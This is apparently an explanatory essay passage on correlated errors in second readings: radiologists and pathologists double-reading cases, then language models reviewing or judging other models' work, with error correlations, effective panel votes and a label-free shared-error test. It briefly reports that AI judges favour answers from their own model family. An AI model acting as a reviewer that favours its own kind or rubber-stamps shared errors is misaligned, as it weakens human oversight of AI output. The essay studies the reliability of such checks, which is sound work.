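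Researchers could estimate how much shared training adds to the overlap in misses by comparing readers who trained together with readers who trained apart. Suppose three radiologists read mammograms containing 100 visible cancers, and each misses 20. Two trained at the same hospital and the third trained abroad. If their errors were independent, any two of them would both miss about four cancers. Suppose instead that each hospital colleague shares eight misses with the radiologist from abroad, and the colleagues share 12 with each other. The difficulty of some cancers would then explain about four of the colleagues' shared misses beyond chance, and their common background another four.

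The two colleagues would disagree on 16 of the cancers, and either of them would disagree with the radiologist from abroad on 24. If a hospital replaced its in-house second reader with the one from abroad, discrepancies on cancers would therefore rise by half, even though all three radiologists are equally good at finding cancers. A similar effect may contribute to the gap between in-house and outside rereading in neuroradiology.

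### Learning the same criteria

Training can make readers overlook the same things, and it can also teach them to give the same name to what they see. For *Differences in diagnostic criteria for gastric carcinoma between Japanese and Western pathologists* (1997), Schlemper, Itabashi and colleagues had eight pathologists from Japan, North America and Europe separately read 35 slides of stomach tissue from 17 Japanese patients. The lesions ranged from harmless reactions, through adenomas (benign tumours) and dysplasia (abnormal growth that may become cancer), to early cancer.

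| Diagnosis by most Western pathologists | Slides | Japanese diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless reaction | 3 | No major difference |
| Low-grade adenoma or dysplasia | 7 | Cancer on 4, suspected cancer on 1, adenoma on 2 |
| High-grade adenoma or dysplasia | 12 | Cancer on 11, suspected cancer on 1 |
| High-grade, with suspected cancer | 6 | Cancer on all 6 |
| Clearly invasive cancer | 7 | No major difference |

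The majority diagnoses of the Western and Japanese pathologists matched on only 11 of the 35 slides, with a kappa of 0.15. Most of the Western pathologists looked mainly for invasion, the spread of abnormal cells into the surrounding tissue. The Japanese pathologists gave more weight to the appearance of the cell nuclei and the structure of the glands, and would diagnose cancer without invasion.

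A second review within either group would have revealed little of this. Imagine one of the 12 high-grade slides at a hospital in Tokyo. The first pathologist diagnoses cancer from the nuclei, and a colleague who learned the same criteria agrees. At a hospital in Toronto, two pathologists look for invasion, find none and agree on dysplasia. Neither hospital records a discrepancy, although one patient has a cancer diagnosis and the other, with identical tissue, does not. The pathologists in each group were not unanimous, so second review would have found some discrepancies, but probably far fewer than the 24 slides in 35 on which the two majorities differed. (The slides included many borderline lesions, so the rate would be much lower in ordinary practice.)

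It is debatable whether either group was wrong. The Japanese pathologists were overcalling if cancer means invasion, but the Western pathologists may have been missing cancers if it means a growth that will invade unless removed. Schlemper and colleagues point out that biopsy diagnoses in Japan almost always match the diagnoses made from tissue later removed by surgery or endoscopy. This is weaker support for the Japanese diagnoses than it seems, because Japanese pathologists presumably apply the same criteria both times.

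A later study of the oesophagus, *The importance of the concept and histological criteria*, provides a better test. In it, 29 Polish, German and Japanese pathologists read 18 slides. Those using Western criteria diagnosed dysplasia, or even a harmless reaction, in many biopsies from patients whose later specimens showed definite invasion, which is cancer by the Western definition too. The biopsies may have missed the invasive part of the tumour, in which case the Western pathologists did not misread the slides, but the Japanese criteria were apparently a better guide to the rest of the tumour.

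The Japanese approach may have a drawback, though. Schlemper and colleagues suggest that it contributes to both Japan's high incidence of stomach cancer and its good survival rates. A country that diagnoses cancer earlier and more freely will have more cancer patients, including some who would have done well anyway. *The Current State of Diagnosis and Treatment for Early Gastric Cancer* reports that the gap between Japanese and Western pathologists narrowed after pathologists proposed an international scheme, the Vienna classification, but that Western pathologists still diagnose high-grade dysplasia in some lesions that the Japanese call cancer.

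Pathologists in the same country can also differ by speciality and generation. *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era* describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which pathologists reread skin lesions from 20 years earlier without knowing the original diagnosis. They diagnosed melanoma in about a third of the lesions that the hospital had originally called atypical moles. A colleague reviewing those slides at the time would probably have agreed with the original diagnosis far more often. The article also reports that skin specialists are more likely than general surgical pathologists to call a borderline lesion an early melanoma. It suggests that the newer, more sensitive readings may include overdiagnosis, so the newer criteria are not necessarily better.

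#### Agreed criteria for breast lesions

Two well-known breast studies show how much difference criteria can make. In 1991 Juan Rosai asked five pathologists with a special interest in breast disease to diagnose 17 borderline lesions using their usual criteria. There was no lesion on which all five agreed. In 1992 Stuart Schnitt and colleagues gave six pathologists written criteria and example slides before they read 24 similar lesions. All six agreed on 14 of them (58%).

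The studies used different pathologists and lesions, so the criteria may not explain all of the difference in their results. But the criteria very likely had some effect, since the pathologists in the earlier study had no common rule for where to draw the line.

Better agreement helps patients, whose treatment should not depend on who reads the slide, but it is not evidence of accuracy. Suppose pathologists agree to call a certain growth cancer if it is wider than 2 mm. Applying that rule only requires measuring the growth, so discrepancies will almost disappear. Only follow-up can show whether women with a 3 mm growth fare worse than women with a 1 mm growth. If the right cut-off is 4 mm, the pathologists will all overcall growths between 2 and 4 mm, and their agreement will make the error harder to notice.

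### Searching for the same things

A reader who is looking for one kind of abnormality can fail to notice another in plain view, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. The best-known demonstration in radiology is by Trafton Drew and colleagues (2013), who asked 24 radiologists to search chest CT scans for lung nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, about 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last scan. Twenty of the radiologists did not report seeing it, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked directly at it.

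If two of these 24 radiologists, picked at random, had double-read that scan, they would both have missed the gorilla 69% of the time, disagreed 29% of the time, and both seen it 2% of the time. Nearly all their agreements would therefore have been shared errors.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a 2024 review, found five papers on inattentional blindness in radiology. Radiologists have no reason to expect a gorilla in a scan, but some of the unexpected objects in these papers were findings that matter to a patient, such as a large breast mass. According to the review, finding one abnormality can also make a radiologist less likely to notice others. An obvious fracture can therefore distract two readers from the same faint tumour.

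The gorilla experiment is poor evidence that training causes shared misses. Drew and colleagues also tested 25 people with no medical training, and none of them noticed the gorilla. The instruction to look for nodules probably contributed more to the misses than years of radiology did, and experience may have helped a little.

Other evidence suggests that radiologists learn to attend to particular things, though not always to particular places. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention* reports no sign that radiologists favoured the right lung when they briefly saw normal chest X-rays, even though nodules are about one and a half times as common there as in the left. A nodule on one side did draw their attention to that side, although it was irrelevant to their task. It had no such effect on untrained people.

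If readers miss the same things mainly because they are given the same task, a hospital could give the second reader a different one. The first radiologist might look for whatever the referring doctor asked about, while the second ignores that question and checks everything else. The two would then disagree more often, but many of the discrepancies would come from the instructions and would be a poor measure of either reader's skill.

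### Seeing what the first reader concluded

Independent readers share an error only if each makes it separately, but a second reader who has seen the first report can repeat an error from it. The radiologist Smith called this repetition "alliterative error", according to *Optimising breast cancer screening reading*.

Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, ran a randomised trial to test whether seeing another pathologist's diagnosis changes a reader's own. Skin pathologists each read 18 biopsies of moles and melanomas. At least a year later, according to MDedge, they reread some of the same biopsies after seeing another pathologist's report. The 149 pathologists made 5,322 interpretations (Physician's Weekly). Their diagnoses tended to shift towards the one they had seen, whether it was more severe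 or milder.

The earlier diagnosis also led some pathologists to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. ("Correct" presumably means matching an expert panel, as in the group's earlier studies, but the earlier diagnosis influenced pathologists whichever standard one uses.) Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) reports a similar effect among pathologists who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them at all. A department therefore cannot rely on its staff to notice this influence or correct for it.

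Most of the pathologists preferred to see the earlier diagnosis when giving a second opinion. This is reasonable, since the first report may mention something the second reader would otherwise overlook. Elmore and colleagues recommend blinding if the aim is an independent diagnosis. As a compromise, second readers could record their own diagnosis before opening the earlier report, then note any change of mind. The hospital would benefit from both opinions and could still calculate a blinded discrepancy rate.

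#### The effect in breast screening

The influence of a visible first opinion is more limited in English breast screening. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* compares 382,490 women whose second reader could not see the first reader's decision with 736,701 whose second reader could. For a woman attending her first screening, its statistical model gives these chances that the second reader would recall her:

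| First reader's decision | Second reader blinded | Second reader not blinded |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Do not recall | 2.33% | 2.32% |

Seeing the first reader's "recall" decision made second readers more likely to recall the woman, but seeing "do not recall" had no measurable effect. One likely reason is that first readers pass about 95% of women, so second readers already expect a normal verdict. In this programme, showing second readers the first opinion seems to produce shared false alarms but not shared misses.

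False alarms still matter, because English centres send discrepancies to arbitration but usually recall a woman directly if both readers want to. Among women whom the first reader wanted to recall, the second reader disagreed in 38.6% of cases when blinded and 33.0% when unblinded. If blinding explains the whole difference, about 2,200 women in the unblinded group missed an arbitration that might have spared some of them further tests.

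Blinding may not explain all of it. Centres chose whether to blind the second reader, and the first readers at unblinded centres also recalled slightly more women, although they had no earlier opinion to influence them. The overall discrepancy rate was 3.6% with blinding and 3.4% without, a much smaller difference than the sixfold one in the meta-analysis of CT studies. A screening reader answers a yes-or-no question, usually with no, whereas a CT report contains many separate judgements, and a second reader who has seen the report can accept any of them without much thought.

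A Dutch study cited in *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* had a different result. Screening found 83% of cancers with blinded double reading and 76% with unblinded. The programme had no arbitration, and blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless lumps. Blinded pairs may therefore have found more cancers partly because they flagged more women.

#### Clinical notes that both readers see

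Two readers who never see each other's opinions can still receive the same referral letter. In *The Influence of Clinical Information in the Histopathologic Diagnosis*, a panel of pathologists diagnosed 99 moles and melanomas, first from the slides alone and later with clinical information. Complete agreement rose from 36 cases to 51, but the number of cases with a consensus diagnosis barely changed, from 89 to 91. The information therefore mostly led dissenters to adopt the panel's existing consensus.

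The information may well have made those dissenters more accurate, since a patient's age and the site of a lesion are evidence. But a wrong note could also raise agreement. If a patient mistakenly says that a mole has not changed since childhood, both pathologists may lean towards a benign diagnosis. Withholding the note from one of them would make their errors more independent but would also deprive that reader of useful evidence, so it makes more sense in research than in patient care.

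### Readers with a different background

If training causes shared misses, a reader with different training should catch some of what two similar readers overlook. Dutch breast screening offers a partial test, because its radiographers and radiologists are trained differently. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) followed 106,093 examinations. Two radiographers read each mammogram and gave a joint verdict, then two radiologists read it without knowing the radiographers' opinion.

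The table shows how much each kind of extra reader would have added to a single radiologist, who found 492 cancers, if the programme had recalled every woman whom anyone flagged:

| Extra reader | Extra women recalled | Extra cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Second radiologist | 158 | 38 |
| Two radiographers | about 760 | 87 |

The radiographers flagged 713 women whom both radiologists had passed, and 64 of these women had cancer. That is about one in 11, compared with roughly one in 430 among all the women whom the radiologists had passed, so the radiographers were picking up signs of cancer. Two radiologists found 36 of the 64 cancers when they re-examined the flagged mammograms. The other 28 were found later, between screenings or at the next one.

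Different training is only one possible explanation. The radiographers flagged many more women, and the eight radiologists in the study tended to find more cancers when they referred more women. A third and fourth radiologist who flagged women as readily as the radiographers did might have found many of the 64. The second radiologist could also see the first one's opinion, which may have reduced what the second one added, although the radiologists tried not to look before deciding. On the other hand, the radiographers attended monthly review sessions led by a breast radiologist, so readers with a separate education might have differed more.

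### When shared training makes readers right together

Good training is worthwhile even though it leads to some shared errors. Medical schools and hospitals teach standard criteria because those criteria usually work, and two well-trained readers mostly agree because both are right. Even the Japanese and Western pathologists had no major differences over harmless reactions and clearly invasive cancers.

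Training can reduce the number of shared errors even while it makes errors more correlated. Suppose two untrained readers each miss 40% of visible cancers, and their misses are independent. After training, each misses only 10%, but they now tend to miss the same cancers, with an error correlation of 0.5:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by each reader | 40% | 10% |
| Missed by both | 16% | 5.5% |
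| Discrepancies | 48% | 9% |
| Share of one reader's misses that the other catches | 60% | 45% |

Patients are much better off after training, because the pair misses about a third as many cancers. A skilled second reader with familiar habits is therefore better for a patient than an unskilled one with unusual habits. But the discrepancy rate has become a worse guide to missed cancers, because it has fallen by a factor of more than five, while each reader's miss rate has fallen by a factor of four and the pair's by about three.

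Experiments on pooling opinions also suggest that trained readers don't mostly make the same errors. Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015), in *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, combined several radiologists' independent readings of the same mammograms, for example by majority vote. The groups recalled more of the women with cancer and fewer of the women without it than single radiologists did. Combining the readings could not have helped if the radiologists had all made the same errors, so some of their errors must have differed.

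The gains from adding radiologists levelled off at about nine, according to Radiology Business' *Collective intelligence*. Shared errors and independent errors could both produce this pattern. If errors are shared, a majority vote cannot correct a mistake that most readers make. If each radiologist instead missed 25% of cancers independently, a majority vote of nine would miss only about 5%, leaving little room for more readers to improve the result.

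### Attempts to make readers differ

#### Choosing the pairs

Since some pairs of readers overlap less than others, a screening programme might do better by choosing who reads with whom. Beam, Sullivan and Layde (1996), in *Effect of human variability on independent double reading in screening mammography*, formed 131 pairs from a national random sample of radiologists. On average, adding a partner's reading raised a radiologist's true-positive rate by 8% to 14% and the false-positive rate by 4% to 10%. With a partner, some radiologists detected many more cancers with few extra false alarms, while others detected few more cancers and had many extra false alarms. A more experienced partner did not necessarily help a less experienced radiologist find more cancers.

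Each pair read only 79 mammograms, according to Relias Media's *Double-reading mammograms may not be better*. With so few, some pairs must have looked complementary by luck.

A later laboratory study by Brennan and colleagues used readings by 16 radiologists to compare 10,395 ways of pairing them. Random pairing improved on single reading by 5 to 8 percentage points, depending on the set of cases and whether the measure was sensitivity, specificity or the share of correct answers. The 20 best schemes improved on single reading by 7 to 10 points and the 20 worst by 3 to 6. The best schemes therefore did only a couple of points better than random pairing. Part of that advantage was probably luck, because some schemes that ranked in the top 20 on these cases would do less well on new ones.

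Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing the pairs of radiologists that double read screening mammograms*, looked for a rule that screening programmes could use to pair readers in advance. They used 3.6 million examinations from Sweden, England and Norway, sorted readers by how many cancers they detected and how many women they flagged, and estimated the effect of pairing readers with similar or opposite records. None of the six strategies differed significantly from random pairing in any of the three countries. In England, for example, detection rates under the strategies ranged from 8.9 to 9.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 9.1 under random pairing.

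A screening programme needs all its readers, so pairing the two best leaves weaker readers to work together, and the gains and losses roughly cancel out. A reader's overall record also does not show which cancers that reader misses. Two radiologists could each detect 80% of cancers, with one missing distorted tissue and the other tiny specks of calcium. They would make an excellent pair, but no one could tell this from their detection rates. To identify such pairs, researchers would need many readers to read the same mammograms, which does not happen in routine screening.

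In a follow-up, Gommers, Abbey and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Radiologists' Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, used statistical models to predict how each radiologist would read an examination. Pairing readers with similar patterns of false alarms sent fewer examinations to arbitration unnecessarily, without a significant loss of detected cancers. The other strategies did no better than random pairing, and some did worse. Ideally, then, two readers would miss different cancers but flag the same harmless spots. Such a pair would produce fewer discrepancies than a random pair, and a larger share of them would be worth discussing.

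#### Pooling opinions

Differences in skill can also make a group less accurate than its best member. *Diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, describes a study by Ralf Kurvers and colleagues of more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by over 140 doctors. The researchers combined diagnoses by majority vote or by following the most confident doctor. The group was more accurate than its best member only when the doctors were about equally accurate. If one doctor errs on 5% of cases and another on 30%, the first is usually better off ignoring the second.

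The institute suggests considering accuracy when pairing radiologists to read mammograms. This is consistent with the finding that such pairing makes no difference to a whole programme. Kurvers and colleagues asked whether a group could outperform its best member, but a screening programme cannot have its best radiologist read everything. Doctors with equal accuracy can also make very different errors, which makes pooling worthwhile.

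The best way to combine opinions depends on why readers miss things. Bownds (2017) quotes research on people searching large images, where pooling opinions helped more than earlier experiments with simple images had suggested. Averaging people's confidence worked better than a majority vote. In a large image, only one or two people may happen to look closely at the right spot, and in a vote, those who overlooked it can overrule them. The research did not necessarily involve radiologists, but a chest CT with hundreds of images poses a similar problem. Letting any one reader prompt another look would suit such cases, though it would also produce more false alarms.

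#### Reversing the reading order

English screening readers work through mammograms in batches of about 35. If their attention fades and both start with the same woman, they will be least alert for the same women at the end of the batch. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) tested a remedy with 1.19 million women at 46 centres. Software randomly assigned the two readers of each batch to read it in the same order or in opposite orders. If fading attention caused shared misses, opposite orders should have turned some of them into discrepancies, and arbitration could then have detected some of the cancers.

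| | Same order | Opposite orders |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected | 0.87% | 0.88% |
| Women recalled | 4.17% | 4.14% |
| Discrepancies | 3.48% | 3.43% |

Having the two readers view the mammograms in opposite orders made no detectable difference to the number of cancers found, even at the centres where the second reader could not see the first one's decision. About 13% of the women in the opposite-order group did not have their mammograms read as planned, too few to hide a large effect. The 95% confidence interval rules out a gain of more than about four cancers per 10,000 women.

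Reversing the reading order did not help because individual readers were as likely to detect a cancer in the 40th woman of a batch as in the first. They did become less cautious, recalling 6.4% of women at the start of a batch but only 4.6% by the 40th. This change did not lead to more discrepancies when the order was reversed, perhaps because the extra recalls early in a batch were mostly false alarms, and different readers are suspicious of different harmless spots.

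## Checking one AI model with another

Language models, the AI systems that write text and computer code, now produce more work than people have time to check. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, cite data from more than 10,000 software developers, in which the time spent reviewing each proposed change rose 91% in teams that relied heavily on AI. People often respond by having a second model review the first one's work, and they take its agreement as reassurance. Like a second reading in a hospital, this cross-model check can't reveal a mistake that both readers make, because the shared mistake produces no discrepancy.

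### The parts of a cross-model check

Most parts of a medical second reading have a rough equivalent:

| Medicine | Language models |
|---|---|
| The same doctor rereads the case | The same model runs again |
| A colleague from the same school | Another model from the same developer |
| A specialist at a referral hospital | A stronger model from another developer |
| Blinded reading | A fresh session, without the conversation that produced the work |
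| Biopsy or follow-up | Running the program, or an answer key |

A model in a new session, or conversation, normally has no access to the previous one. This only partly blinds a reviewing model, because it gets the first model's answer but not the reasoning behind it. Reviewing this way therefore resembles peer-review scoring. Full blinding would mean giving the second model only the original problem and comparing the two answers afterwards. Most of the error correlations below come from tests of that kind, in which one model could not have copied another's mistake.

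Two models can also share an error because they lack the same information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a function that used a straight line to estimate an interest rate between two known points, although the convention in that field was to use a logarithmic method. Claude, a model from the same family as the one that wrote the code, reviewed the function five times. Each time it raised a concern about whether the data were in order, then declared the function correct. This agreement offered little reassurance because nothing in the code showed which method was right. A written specification would have helped more than a sixth review. Similarly, correcting a wrong referral letter helps two radiologists more than adding a third who reads the same letter.

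### Choosing the same wrong answer

Hospitals rarely find out which cases both readers got wrong. Researchers who test models can count shared errors by using questions with known answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) did this for more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On Helm, a public leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

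So on Helm, comparing two models' answers would reveal about 40% of the questions both get wrong. Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even two readers with nothing in common would often choose the same one.

More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers and had different designs. This may be because they miss only the hardest and most misleading questions. Mistakes in the answer key would have the same effect, since two models that both gave the right answer would both be marked wrong. But some overlap is hard to explain in either way. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Models bought from two companies may therefore not act as two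 different readers.

Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This "judge" overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer, because it marked shared errors as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong where its own were wrong. The study of children's chest X-rays that used the second reading as its gold standard had the same problem.

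### The effective number of votes

A panel of several models might seem safer than a single reviewer, which may share the first model's mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families (a family is one developer's line of related models). Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The right answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

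Kohli measured how much the panel was worth with a formula from survey statistics. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 for a right answer, and let v be the variance of that score, a measure of how much it varies from item to item. The average score of k independent judges has a variance of v/k. If the errors of each pair of judges have a correlation of φ, the variance of the average is larger:

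v × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

The effective number of votes, n, is the number of independent judges whose average would vary just as much. Setting v/n equal to the expression above gives:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The average correlation (φ) between the nine judges was 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation would bring that number closer to 1/φ, about 2.6, but never past it.

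The number describes variance and does not justify using a smaller panel. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used the same formula in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* and point out that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. In Kohli's test, the majority was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar data sets the best judge beat the panel, though identifying the best judge requires an answer key.

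All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02%. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but did not all choose the same answer, so there was a discrepancy to investigate.

Some of these errors are debatable, because the 100 people often disagreed too. Of the 51 items that every judge got wrong, 36 were among the third of items that people disagreed on most. But ambiguity cannot explain the whole correlation. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the answer key is fixed, the same nine judges had a correlation of 0.44 and were worth 1.99 independent votes.

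Kohli also estimated how much of the correlation came from some items being harder than others. Shuffling the errors among items that people found about equally difficult left a correlation of only 0.06. This probably understates the role of difficulty, because the items people disagree on may not be the ones that are hard for models.

#### The comparison with human panels

Kohli reports that human panels are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes and suggests that the deficit is specific to language models. The evidence for this is weak because Kohli simulated the panels, drawing ten of the 100 human labels for each item and treating the people who gave them as interchangeable. A panel simulated this way represents strangers picked from a crowd, who probably share fewer habits than two pathologists in the same department.

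The answer key also favours the humans, because it is the majority opinion of the same 100 people. If 90 of them misread a sentence in the same way, their reading becomes the right answer. Their shared error then doesn't count as an error, and any models that read the sentence correctly count as sharing a mistake. On the data set with only two possible answers, no more than half the people can be wrong about any item. This keeps the average correlation between human errors below 0.5, however similar the people are, while the models' errors have no such limit.

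If Kohli applied the same formula to the ten simulated votes, the human figures imply error correlations of about 0.08 to 0.16. Estimates for radiologists are higher, about 0.2 for visible cancers on Norwegian mammograms and 0.48 for small lung nodules on CT. Kohli's judges, at 0.33 to 0.39 on the three sentence tasks, fall between the two radiologist estimates. The tasks differ too much to rank the groups, but these figures give no clear reason to think trained specialists err more independently than models.

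Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, enlarged the panel to 32 models on the same three human-labelled collections and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also measured how closely the spread of the models' answers matched the spread of the people's, a comparison that does not need a single right answer. The 32 models matched it about as closely as two to four people drawn at random would.

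### Different developers and newer models

If shared training causes shared errors, models from different developers should have fewer errors in common. Several studies have compared error correlations within and between model families. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, used a mix of test questions, and *SynthAVE* (2026) had models check product labels for online shops. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked 15 publicly downloadable models whether various claims were true.

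| Study | Models or set-ups | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen | 15 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Kohli | 9 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Using a reviewer from a different model family usually helps a little, but the correlation between the models' errors remains well above zero. In Kohli's panel, the two judges with the most similar errors were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from rival companies; their errors had a correlation of 0.60. Another reason to avoid a reviewer from the same family is that judges from all four families tested in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) favoured their own family's answers, rather like hospital departments ruling on their own discrepancies.

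The bottom row of the table covers the newest models. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three developers, on 400 RewardBench items. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The formulas for two readers show what this means for a cross-model check. For two judges who each err on 8% of 1,000 items:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.56 |
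|---|---|---|
| Both wrong | 6 | 48 |
| Discrepancies | 147 | 65 |

All four judges are equally accurate, but the correlated pair has fewer than half as many discrepancies as the other pair, and its second judge would catch only about 40% of the first judge's errors.

Gorbett and colleagues found that lowering the correlation between models' errors does not always reduce shared errors by much. They got each model's verdict from a probe, a simple classifier that predicts "true" or "false" from the model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models wrongly accepted about a fifth of the false claims, so they would have shared many errors even if their errors had been independent.

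Correlation matters more when the models are accurate. In the 8% example, seven-eighths of the shared errors would disappear if the models' errors were independent. But it is hard to find an equally good model whose errors are independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between strong commercial models and small downloadable ones, but the small ones were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adding five of them to six strong models doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of all 11 was right on 91.5% of the items, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On a second test, where the strong models were hardly better than the weak ones, the mixed panel did best. Kurvers and colleagues found a similar pattern when they pooled doctors' diagnoses.

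More accurate models tend to make more correlated errors, and stronger models have come out since Hossain and colleagues ran their tests. If that trend holds, the discrepancy rate will understate the newer models' errors by even more.

### A test that needs no answer key

Gorbett and colleagues also devised a way to prove, without knowing any right answers, that models share some errors. Each model separately judges the two claims in a pair, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72."

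A model that accepts both claims has contradicted itself and must be wrong about one of them. If two models both accept both claims, they have both accepted the false one, whichever it is, and that is a certain shared error. The other ways of sharing an error leave no such proof:

| First model accepts | Second model accepts | What the verdicts prove without an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims | Both claims | A shared error |
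| Both claims | Only "larger" | An error by the first model only |
| Only "larger" | Only "larger" | Nothing |
| Only "smaller" | Only "smaller" | Nothing |

Both models are wrong in the third row and right in the fourth, but their verdicts form the same pattern. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If both also accept the true claim in six of those ten, the test shows that the shared error rate is at least 6%, when the real rate is 10%.

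Radiologists who reread their own films provide the same kind of evidence. If two readings of a film contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but matching readings could both be wrong.

On three of the data sets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their text answers were false, and the test could certify 2% to 11% as false without labels. Gorbett and colleagues first corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. The test works worst for models that rarely contradict themselves. If a developer trains a model not to contradict itself, the certified rate will fall towards zero, even if the model is wrong just as often. A low rate is therefore no evidence that two models rarely share errors.

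### Questions that every model gets wrong

Some mistakes would survive any number of models. If every model in a pool gets a question wrong, no vote can produce the right answer, and neither can a program that chooses which model to trust. Chen calls the share of such questions β, so the accuracy of any of these methods is at most 1 − β. (A reviewer that writes a new answer of its own can do better.)

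The correlation between pairs of models does not reveal β. Here are two invented pools of three models, each answering four questions:

| | Models wrong in pool A | Models wrong in pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | None | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Question 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Question 3 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| Question 4 | 2 and 3 | 3 |

In both pools, every model gets two questions wrong and every pair of models shares exactly one error, so all the error rates and correlations are identical. But in pool A at least one model answers each question correctly, while in pool B every model gets question 1 wrong.

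Chen tested up to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate predicted from correlations between pairs of models. On difficult programming problems, 18 models all failed on five of 63. But on every multiple-choice science question, at least one of 52 models was right. When Chen asked 79 of the science questions again without the answer options, every model failed on ten.

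When dozens of models choose from a few options, some are bound to be right by luck, so multiple-choice tests can understate how often models fail together. The counts are small, though, and a panel of five language models graded the answers to science questions asked without options, so grading errors could account for some of the ten.

### Whether a second model catches more mistakes

The evidence so far suggests that a second model will repeat many of the first one's mistakes, but *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points the other way. It examines errors that a model repeats in all 16 of its answers to the same question. Running the same model again cannot reveal such errors, and in the study's tests, larger models made about as many of them as smaller ones. But when Qwen2.5-14B made one, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

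This is much lower than Kim and colleagues' 60%, but the two figures measure different things. Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong, while Tan and colleagues included those that the second model got right. Tan and colleagues also left out cases in which Llama gave the same wrong answer only some of the time. Even so, 9.6% could be well above chance. For instance, if Llama made consistent errors on 3% of all questions, it would be making them about three times as often on the questions where Qwen did as on questions overall.

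Tan and colleagues then tested whether a second model's internal activity helped to identify these errors in answers by the small model Qwen2.5-7B. The score is the chance that the method finds a wrong answer more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Second model | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.825 |
| Smaller, same family | 0.836 |
| Smaller, different family | 0.845 |
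| Larger, same family | 0.869 |
| Larger, different family | 0.879 |

Using a checking model from a different family helped, but using a larger one helped more. The best checker was both larger and from a different family, much as a referral hospital offers a second reader who is more expert and works at another institution.

#### Planted errors

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested AI reviewers on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written the material and planted the errors. A review by Claude Opus 4.6 in a fresh session, combined with one by GPT-5.4, found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), compared with 64 (42.7%) for two reviews by Claude Opus 4.6.

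The difference may arise because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer rather than because it is a different model. On the material for which every review worked, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors, and the mixed pair found 82. Chance could easily explain a gap that small. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different but weaker model, did no better than the original model.

The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw output, and Song excluded one set of same-model self-reviews because its origin was uncertain. Software matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors partly by Korean keywords, and nobody checked the matches by hand. In the run behind the headline figure, 20 of the 30 same-model reviews were in English, so the software may have undercounted the errors they found. But that was the best of the three same-model runs, and even the worst mixed pair (44.7%) found slightly more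 errors than the best same-model pair.

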